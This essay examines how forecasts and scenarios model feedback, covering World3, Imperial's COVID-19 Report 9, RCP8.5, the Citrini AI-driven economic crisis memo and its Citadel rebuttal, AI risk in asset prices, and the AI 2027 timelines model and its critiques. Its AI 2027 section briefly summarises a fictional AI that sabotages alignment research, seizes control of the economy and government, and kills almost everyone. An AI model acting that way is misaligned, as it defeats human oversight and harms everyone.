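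The economist William Nordhaus published the best-known criticism in 1973, under the title "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He was responding directly to Jay Forrester's *World Dynamics*, the model that World3 grew from. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not estimated the equations from data and had left out prices and technical progress. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it, recycle it or switch to aluminium, while mining companies look for new deposits. Nordhaus showed that modest changes of this kind could turn the model's forecast of collapse into one of continued growth.

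Nordhaus was right that a model of scarcity should include prices, the main way that economies respond to it. *The Limits to Growth* had included runs with abundant energy, recycling and pollution control, but these only postponed the collapse. It also argued that markets and inventions take time to respond, so adding them to the model doesn't guarantee that it avoids collapse. And prices respond only to shortages of things that people buy and sell. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, but for most of history a factory paid nothing for polluting a river.

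The historical evidence is mixed. In 1980, Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and won. But economists who later checked other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won the bet in most of them.

The standard run in *The Limits to Growth* puts the collapse in this century, though some critics say the book predicted that the world would run out of resources by 2000. Graham Turner compared the model with thirty years of data in 2008 and found that the standard run matched best. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that two other runs matched best, one that assumes doubled resources and collapses, and one that assumes rapid technical progress and avoids the worst of the collapse. Because the runs nearly agree until about 2020, these comparisons mostly confirm that the modellers got the growth phase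 right, which a simple trend line might also have done. In 2023 a group adjusted World3 to newer data and still got overshoot and collapse, but they kept the model's structure, which Nordhaus had disputed.

An AI scenario that includes responses from regulators, markets and the public may still end badly. If it ends well, that may be only because its author assumed those responses would be quick.

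### COVID-19 and people who react to deaths

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9. It projected about 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people didn't change their behaviour. The report called that case unlikely. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home.

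By 2023, doctors had recorded COVID-19 on more than 220,000 death certificates in the United Kingdom, and the American death toll had passed 1.1 million. Both countries had closed schools and businesses and later vaccinated most adults, so these tolls do not test the report's projection for an epidemic with no response. Critics have nonetheless treated the gap between that projection and the tolls as a failed prediction.

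People did change their behavior without being ordered to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to count visits to American businesses in spring 2020. Visits fell by about 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that drop. Most of it came from people choosing to stay away, especially where more people nearby had died.

A simple epidemic model shows how much difference this kind of reaction can make. Report 9 assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9% of infected people would die. As people recover and become immune, each case infects fewer others. Once 58% of the population has been infected, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the epidemic starts to shrink. By then so many people are infectious that it continues until about 88% have caught the disease. In a country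 of 66 million, that means about 520,000 deaths, close to the figure from Imperial's far more detailed model.

Joshua Weitz and colleagues were among the researchers who added a reaction to deaths in 2020. In a simple version of their model, the number of people each case infects is

2.4 × s / (1 + d/d₀)

where s is the share of people still susceptible, d is the number of deaths per day and d₀ is the number of daily deaths at which people halve their risky contacts. Suppose d₀ is 500. When deaths are low, people mix and the epidemic grows. When deaths are high, they stay at home and it shrinks. Deaths settle near the level at which each case infects exactly one other person, which at first is about 700 a day. Without the reaction, they would peak at nearly 20,000 a day.

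The reaction cuts the peak by more than 95% but the final toll by only about a third. People respond to the number dying now, and when it drops they go out again. At a few hundred deaths a day, the country loses about 180,000 people in the first year and about 270,000 by the end of the second. If no vaccine arrives, the toll slowly approaches 350,000, because the epidemic can't fade away until 58% of people have been infected. The calculation leaves out the weeks between infection and death, a delay that can turn the plateau into repeated waves.

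In a real epidemic, spreading the deaths out can save many more lives than this, because hospitals can cope and scientists have time to develop a vaccine. But the reaction doesn't produce the vaccine by itself. Similarly, if people restrict AI systems after each visible accident and relax when the accidents stop, they may keep accidents at a tolerable level for years without making the systems any safer. The extra time would be valuable if researchers used it to find a lasting solution, but reacting to accidents would not help if the first one were irreversible.

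### A worst case presented as business as usual

RCP8.5 is one of four pathways that climate modellers prepared for the IPCC's assessment of 2013 and 2014. The number is the extra heating by 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Its developers placed it near the top of the range of scenarios without climate policy, but many researchers and journalists later called it "business as usual".

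In "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading" (*Nature*, January 2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to treating the RCP8.5 emissions scenario as the likely outcome. In RCP8.5, coal use grew about fivefold by the end of the century and warming reached nearly 5°C. They estimated that the policies already in force would lead to about 3°C. Coal use had stopped growing quickly, governments had adopted climate policies, and wind and solar power had become much cheaper. Solar power had a positive feedback in which larger sales brought down the price and the lower price increased sales, and this helped slow the growth of coal use.

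Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year by showing that it matched total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within about 1%. This defense has the same weakness as the early matches for World3, because the climate pathways had barely separated by 2020. A better argument for studying high-end warming is that the climate has positive feedback too. As it warms, thawing permafrost and drying forests can release more carbon, so concentrations could rise further than human emissions alone would suggest. Hausfather and Peters accepted this risk as a reason to keep studying such outcomes, as long as nobody presented them as the most likely.

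Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set of scenarios for the next round of climate model comparisons. They judged emissions as high as those in the old top pathway to be implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Their new high pathway has lower emissions. The likely outcome is still harmful. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century.

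RCP8.5 was useful for testing what severe warming would do, but presenting this extreme case as the default was a mistake. Doing so also made climate policy look more effective than it was, because people compared the results of policy with a future that was already unlikely. Readers of an AI scenario can make the same mistake by treating a story about the fastest plausible progress as the author's central forecast.

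### Disasters that people foresaw

Outcomes were mostly milder than the worst cases in the forecasts above, but people have also foreseen disasters and failed to stop them. In the 1980s, inshore fishing crews off Newfoundland warned that the northern cod were disappearing. Government scientists at first overestimated the stock, partly because they relied on the catches of large trawlers. Better equipment let these trawlers keep finding the remaining shoals, so their catches stayed high while the number of fish fell. When the scientists corrected their estimates and advised cutting the quota by more than half, the government made a much smaller cut because it feared job losses. In 1992 it had to close the fishery, which put tens of thousands of people out of work.

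All the usual feedback was present. Scientists monitored the fish stock, officials set quotas and the industry had good reason to want the stock to last. But the catch data were misleading, and once they improved, the immediate cost of acting on them was too high. In New Orleans the warning was even more specific. In July 2004 officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane that flooded the city. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded it and killed more than a thousand people along the Gulf Coast.

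We can't reliably work out how often people respond in time by counting such cases against the averted ones, because nobody has an unbiased list. Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of doomsday and guesses that the collection is far from complete. Most of the predictions also attribute the destruction to God, so they are weak evidence about forecasts based on measured trends.

Schubert's examples of sleepwalk bias came mostly from disasters that people had averted. Lists of fishery collapses have the opposite bias, because they omit fisheries where managers cut the quota in time. The four forecasts in this section are also a poor sample, because forecasts often become famous by being dramatic or badly wrong.

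To get a fair count, researchers would have to record warnings before anyone knows the outcome, along with the date, the probability and any conditions. They would also have to decide how to score warnings that people acted on. The 1960 population paper was wrong as a prediction, but its condition stopped holding, and as a warning it recommended roughly the fall in births that later took place. Recent warnings are even harder to score because, as Shendruk notes, they rarely include dates and are usually stated as probabilities. If someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and none occurs, that one result can't show whether 10% was too high.

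## Would markets stop an economic collapse caused by AI?

The best-known story of an economic collapse caused by AI is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which spread under the title "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak in October 2026. Citrini, a little-known investment research firm, published it in February 2026. The investor Alap Shah contributed the idea.

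### The Citrini scenario

The story begins with AI systems that write software well enough for companies to stop renting it. ServiceNow, a real company that charges clients for each employee who uses its software, loses 15% of its licences at clients that lay off 15% of their staff. It then lays off 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI. Other firms do the same, which creates a loop:

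1. AI improves, and firms use it to replace office workers.
2. Those workers take worse jobs or find none, so they spend less.
3. Firms that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy more AI to cut costs.
4. The extra money pays for better AI, which replaces more workers.

The layoffs hurt the economy badly because the people who lose their jobs spend a lot. The top 10% of American earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so Citrini Research estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut non-essential spending by 3% to 4%. One product manager in the story goes from earning $180,000 a year to driving for Uber for $45,000. Many others do the same, which pushes down drivers' pay too.

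The damage then spreads to credit. Software companies default on loans that lenders made assuming customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Life insurers hold much of this debt, so the losses threaten household savings, and regulators force the insurers to raise money when few investors will provide it. Share prices crash in November 2027. By June 2028 house prices are falling in San Francisco, Seattle and Austin, and borrowers with excellent credit records are starting to miss mortgage payments. The $13 trillion mortgage market hasn't failed yet. If it does, the memo's narrator expects the fall in share prices to approach the 57% drop of the 2008 financial crisis.

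Citrini Research calls this a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake", using "negative" to mean harmful. The standard term is positive feedback. Ordinary recessions tend to correct themselves. When builders have put up too many houses, for example, they stop building, interest rates fall, and building eventually becomes profitable again. But in Citrini's scenario, the AI causing the layoffs keeps getting better and cheaper.

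The preface describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to prepare investors for unlikely but severe losses. Many investors took it seriously anyway. That week's fall in share prices may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). Investors could have reacted without expecting the story to come true. Someone who newly gave it a 2% chance would have reason to value shares only about 0.8% lower.

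Shah soon went further than the preface, with comments closer to a warning than to an illustrative scenario. In Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), he called for a tax on gains from AI and described how 5% of white-collar workers could lose their jobs within 18 months.

### The missing brakes

Two days after the memo appeared, Frank Flight replied for the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026). He identified several kinds of negative feedback that Citrini had omitted or dismissed, but he didn't quite destroy the scenario, despite the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Citrini had considered a few kinds of negative feedback, arguing that weak demand wouldn't slow spending on AI, because firms would pay for AI out of the wages they saved, and that interest-rate cuts couldn't make human work valuable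 again. But it modelled the positive feedback in detail and hardly considered who would benefit from the savings.

Flight points out that lower prices raise real incomes, meaning what people can buy with their money. AI agents in Citrini's story find people cheaper insurance, cancel subscriptions they don't use, and cut the commission for a home buyer's agent from at least 2.5% to under 1%. On a $500,000 house, the lower commission saves at least $7,500, which somebody can spend on something else. Citrini counts the real estate agent's loss but not this gain.

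Falling prices help most people who keep their jobs. The product manager, who now earns a quarter of her old salary, would need prices to fall by 75% to live as she did. Her mortgage payments wouldn't fall with prices, because she owes a fixed number of dollars. Falling prices and wages can therefore make a debt crisis worse.

One firm in the story used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million its staff have lost, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the rest goes to the firm's owners, or to its customers if it cuts prices. Suppose the staff would have spent $27 million of their lost pay, and the people who now have the money spend or invest $15 million. Demand then falls by $12 million, less than half the $27 million someone would calculate by looking only at the staff.

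Citrini also describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches the real economy. Flight objects that this is impossible, because the accounts match all output with consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. If measured output is rising, total demand must be rising too. This is a good objection to Ghost GDP but not to the rest of the scenario, in which output starts to fall in early 2027. The accounts also balance in a depression, because firms that can't sell their products make fewer of them.

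**The price of computing.** If firms replaced office workers in large numbers, they would need far more chips, data centres and electricity. Flight argues that this demand would push up the price of computing until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks. In the story, an AI agent does the product manager's work for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. That price would have to rise 75-fold to save her job, but a much smaller rise would protect workers whose pay is closer to the cost of AI.

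Some of these prices are already rising. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), reports that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to increase overall inflation. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), finds that these increases are being passed on to buyers of consumer electronics. But Carollo et al. also cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, about four years of progress would offset even a 75-fold rise in the price of computing. Scarce chips could delay the replacement of workers, but they would stop it only if these efficiency gains slowed.

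Flight expects firms to adopt AI slowly, along an S-curve, and notes that the share of people using it daily for work was fairly stable in early 2026. In Citrini's story, the firms that AI threatens most adopt it fastest because they can't risk waiting. Slow adoption gives people more time to retrain or retire, but it doesn't limit how many jobs AI can eventually do.

When spending falls, a central bank can cut interest rates, which makes it cheaper to build houses or expand a business. Citrini is right that this won't persuade a firm to rehire a manager whom AI can replace, but lower rates may still create other jobs. A government can also replace lost spending directly by giving people money. In an economy with idle workers and plenty of computing power, these payments would be less likely than usual to cause inflation.

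Raising the money would be harder, because the US government relies heavily on taxing wages. In the scenario, federal revenue is 12% below forecast, and politicians argue about taxing AI computing while the slump deepens. The collapse therefore depends as much on this delay as on AI. Flight expects democracies to act but doesn't estimate how long they would take.

### If AI could do nearly all work

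Flight concludes that AI could cause a lasting slump only under five conditions: much faster adoption, the replacement of nearly all workers, no government response, very little new investment and no limit on computing. It seems unlikely that all five would hold at once. But an economy can suffer a severe, shorter slump without them. In slumps that AI didn't cause, American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and nearly 15% in April 2020. Markets and governments helped to end those slumps but didn't prevent them.

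The conditions also aren't independent. If AI could do nearly all work cheaply, several brakes would weaken together:

- People who lost their jobs could not rely on new kinds of work, because AI could do that too.
- Adoption would probably speed up, since AI could do much of the work of reorganising a firm, and new firms could start with almost no staff.
- Lower prices would help only people who still had an income.
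- Employers would have little reason to pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could do the same job. At $2,400 a year, an American couldn't live on that wage.

Owners would still spend or invest their profits, so total output might not collapse, and could even boom while most people had no share in it. Flight accepts that workers' share of national income could collapse in this case, and relies on owners' spending, new investment and redistribution to sustain demand. Of these, redistribution would matter most to people who own little.

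*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an essay by Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents. Sperling argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. That could work even if AI could do those jobs, as long as people still wanted a human to do them.

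Flight's broader case for optimism is itself a trend extrapolation. Over the past century, new technologies have kept growth in rich countries near 2% a year without making workers obsolete, and Flight suggests AI may do the same. Citrini Research replies that every new job in the past needed a human to do it. The historical record isn't enough to settle this, because no earlier machine could learn most of the new jobs it helped create.

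### The evidence from 2026

Citrini's recession doesn't begin until 2027, so data from 2026 can test only the early steps of the loop. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence, using records from the payroll company ADP. They found no economy-wide job losses that they could link to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

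The number of these young workers fell by about 11% from November 2022, while the number in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people. It was concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

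Economists disagree about what caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version of the study came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they control for exposure to higher rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. They also caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, cites similar findings on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, which is suspiciously early because ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

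A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, looks at office jobs more broadly. According to Irwin and Brown, it estimates that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The researchers say the gap comes from firms hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The 1.5 million is also an extrapolation, so if the old trend would have slowed without AI, some of those jobs would never have existed.

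Citrini's report also gives a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on the trend. It implies that a 2% fall in white-collar employment should cut spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4% and begin to drag down other jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023, but the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

The rule may have failed because the loop in the scenario depends on well-paid people losing their jobs. A 23-year-old who never gets a first office job has little spending to cut and usually no mortgage to default on. A hiring freeze could still hurt the economy later, since fewer people would have the experience to do senior jobs, but it would take much longer to start a financial crisis.

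The AI investment boom has added to demand. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated its effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three-quarters of that extra spending went on imports, so it raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the effect of higher share prices, the boom raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. This weakens one of Flight's brakes, at least for the United States, because profits spent on imported chips create most of their jobs abroad.

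Furman's analysis also includes an example of negative feedback. The US economy was already near full employment, with inflation above the central bank's target, so the extra demand tended to push up interest rates and discourage other investment. Over the past year, construction of non-residential buildings other than data centres and power facilities fell by 13%. Interest rates aren't the only possible cause, but the fall is what one would expect if AI were competing with other projects for money and builders.

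Furman's simulation implies that if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, which would not be a recession. But Furman warns in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly. The collapse Citrini describes spreads mainly through the financial system, so the simulation isn't a good test of it. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* gives a larger estimate, with investment and the stock boom together adding more than a percentage point to GDP growth.

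A financial crisis could also start because AI disappoints investors. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) presents an estimate that data centres could require investment worth 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, increasingly financed by forms of debt that hide the risk. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending. In Citrini's story the AI companies prosper while their customers' workers suffer, so a regulator who prepared only for that story would be unprepared for a crisis that starts with the AI companies failing.

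So far the evidence favours Flight's view of the economy over Citrini's. Carollo and colleagues also judge the effects on jobs to be small and mixed, and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. But AI hasn't yet displaced enough people to test how well market feedback would slow a collapse.

### Would markets guard against extinction?

Markets and regulators can punish visible faults, as they did with the self-driving car company Cruise, and some of the resulting fixes could also make a serious accident less likely. This pressure is much weaker for a disaster that would kill people who never bought the product. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion could release a system with a 99% chance of adding $200 billion to its value and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Counting only money, its shareholders have an expected gain of $198 billion and an expected loss of $10 billion. They would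 die too, but nearly all the harm would fall on other people. Competition makes this worse if each company thinks a rival will take the risk anyway.

Investors who see the danger can't easily correct the price of AI shares, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end. Betting against the shares pays only if other investors become frightened first, or if a smaller disaster hits the AI company but leaves the financial system working. Share prices can therefore be high even when the risk of extinction is high.

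### What interest rates can reveal

Interest rates might be more informative, because people who expect the world to end can benefit from borrowing before it does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. To attract savings, borrowers would have to offer more. A simple version of the standard formula is

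r = ρ + θg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The number θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. With 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If people expect AI to raise growth to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 10% chance of extinction each year, the rate rises to 13%. A long-term rate is roughly the average of the short-term rates expected over its term, so it should rise well before the change arrives. If investors were sure that growth of 30% would begin in fifteen years, a thirty-year rate would already be about 17%.

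Interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post. Their explanation was that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive for decades or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. We can't tell from the rates alone which is right.

A person who sees a 50% chance of extinction still has to repay a loan if humanity survives, and may prefer to save for that outcome. Banks also won't lend most people large sums based on such a belief, so a worried minority has little effect on interest rates.

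Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also disputes the part of the argument about growth, objecting that growth "is not really one thing". If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, they would have little reason to save. But if they expect it to produce something new and expensive, such as a treatment that slows ageing, they may save more to afford it. People who expect AI to take their jobs also have a reason to save, even if they think the economy will boom.

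The best direct test found the opposite of what the simple formula predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the returns investors demand for holding the bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

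The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions whether the usual explanation, that investors responded to these releases by expecting less growth, is complete. Investors may instead have become more worried about their own incomes and bought government bonds for safety. Similarly, in Citrini's scenario, the ten-year yield drops from 4.3% to 3.2% as investors begin to expect a slump. If news of faster AI progress can lower long-term rates, low rates are weak evidence that investors expect AI to progress slowly.

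Even if interest rates accurately reflected the risk of extinction, they would do little to reduce it. A real rate of 13% would make data centres much more expensive to finance, but it would do the same to houses, hospitals and research on AI safety. An AI company that expected its revenue to double every year could still afford to borrow.

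## How did AI 2027 extrapolate, and has its projection held?

Citrini's collapse spreads through a whole economy, but in *AI 2027* the decisive events happen inside one company that uses AI to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a month-by-month story and published the forecasting model behind its dates, so it is one of the few AI scenarios that anyone can check against events. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher.

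AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Through 2025 and 2026, its AI systems get steadily better at writing code. By early 2027 they do nearly all of its programming, and China steals the latest one. The systems then design better successors so quickly that OpenBrain has a superintelligence within about a year. Its staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, a departing employee leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the authors considered more likely, OpenBrain races on, the AI gains control of the economy and the government, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

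AI 2027 gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", but also calls the task impossible. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the authors tried to get the main points right, such as the date and whether the AI would be misaligned, and filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. They couldn't just write down the most likely event for each month. If something startling has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%.

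The year in the title was also easy to misread. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts, but their median forecasts were later, so they gave it less than a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The timelines model forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extends the trend in METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* bases these horizons on the average time taken by the people who complete each task. Lifland and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic used the horizon at 80% success instead of the usual 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured in early 2025, the horizon was about 15 minutes at 80% success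 and about 50 minutes at 50%.

The forecasters then had to make four choices:

1. They set the current doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9. METR had found seven months for 2019 to 2025, but about four since 2024.
2. They chose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower.
3. They chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic said 1.5 months of human work and Lifland said 10 years, because METR's tasks are easier than real engineering in several ways.
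4. They estimated how much AI would speed up AI research along the way, which brings every date forward.

In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6. The time needed for all the doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is January 2029 if the count starts in April 2025. In general, if the first doubling takes T months and each later doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after T/α months. The hyperbolic population forecast, which becomes infinite in 2026, is the special case in which α is about one half.

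This table shows when each curve reaches a given horizon, without the speed-up from AI research. A year here means 2,000 working hours.

| 80% horizon | Doublings | Exponential (months) | Superexponential (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 256 hours (about 1.5 months of work) | 10 | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16,384 hours (about 8 years of work) | 16 | 72 | 36.7 |
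| About 134,000 years of work | 30 | 135 | 43.1 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the required horizon by a factor of 80. That difference puts their dates more than two years apart on the exponential curve but less than eight months apart on the superexponential curve. The model gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth when it included the speed-up from AI research and used Lifland's middle estimates for everything else.

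A population can't be infinite, so an equation that predicts one must fail before that date. The forecasters think a time horizon can be infinite, because an AI that can do at least 80% of the tasks people can do, however long those tasks take people, has a horizon with no upper limit. METR's original paper made the same argument. Lifland also argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes new knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error-correction, which help with all long tasks at once.

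These arguments give some reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, if such an AI is possible, but they don't establish when. AXRP's interviewer asked why that should happen in 2027 and not, say, 2053. Lifland replied that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, criticized the model's assumptions and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. AI Futures Project answered at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives its views as of early December 2025.

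titotal's main complaint was that the forecasters had given 40% or more of the probability to one peculiar curve without much justification. They had fixed the 10% reduction without any range of uncertainty. One of their arguments was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it really is. The authors dropped that argument and agreed that their case had been underdeveloped. But they concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more weight, and Lifland now gives it 90%.

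Lifland also tried to estimate the reduction from his own experience of programming, without looking at what his answers implied for the forecast. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Comparing weeks with years implied 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%, so the forecast date depends heavily on the reduction, which nobody has measured. Lifland doesn't consider his estimates strong evidence, and the team settled on 8%, partly because 30% fitted past data badly.

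The formula T/α doesn't contain the starting horizon. titotal objected that an AI with a one-nanosecond horizon would therefore reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a 15-minute horizon. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. This answers the objection, since by their rule an AI starting at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and more than 160 years to reach an infinite horizon. But their reply also means that the forecast depends on getting today's doubling time right. At METR's long-run figure of seven months, the horizon would become infinite after 70 months instead of 45.

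titotal was right about several problems in the code. The forecasters assumed that AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between the two, the code used 3.06. Lifland had meant it to interpolate only the gain above normal speed (from 0.1 to 7.5), which gives 1.87. Because of this error, the code also implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had put the gain from AI tools at between 3% and 30%.

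Fixing the error pushed the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. After further corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the authors themselves, the median had moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and called such revisions normal. They may be, but a forecast that moves by more than two years when someone checks the code was not good evidence for a particular year. Lifland's own median was 2030, later than either version of the model gave, because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

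The second version of the model, which Lifland preferred, starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering. The write-up described fitting an S-curve to past scores, but titotal found that the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal first said the write-up left those dates out, then withdrew the claim. The forecasters agreed that the text was unclear and rewrote it. titotal also complained that they had guessed the ceiling of the S-curve. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, it came out close to the existing scores, a result titotal didn't believe either. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score then rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, so the forecasters' guess did better than the fitted ceiling.

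The authors had also publicised a graph of rising time horizons that didn't come from the model. Alexander and Kokotajlo cited new AI results near its curve as weak evidence for the forecast. They later apologised for the graph, which had its own bug. They noted, however, that the model's actual path for 2025 was lower, so the new results would have looked even better against it.

titotal's most important point was that many curves fit the same few measurements. The table gives six of titotal's examples and the dates at which they reach Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds.

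| Assumption about the trend | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's estimates | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

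The authors agreed and said the passage would have suited their own blog. In August 2026 they still placed coding automation in the future, which counts against the top row and probably the second. The other rows remain possible.

titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The authors answered that people have to make those decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to start law school is betting on how soon AI will transform legal work, even if they never put a number on it. They think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems reasonable, provided that people treat the output as a wide range of dates. titotal's advice to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty is compatible with this, and the authors endorsed it.

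### Later by years, then earlier again

In December 2025 the team replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from modelling limits that the first version had left out or treated crudely. Using Lifland's middle estimates, the date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, for these reasons:

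- AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated, partly because new ideas get harder to find (about two years).
- Computing power and staff grow more slowly than the old model assumed (about one year).
- Researchers need computing power to run experiments, however fast AI writes the code (about one year).
- New estimates of other quantities, mainly the time-horizon trend, account for about another year.

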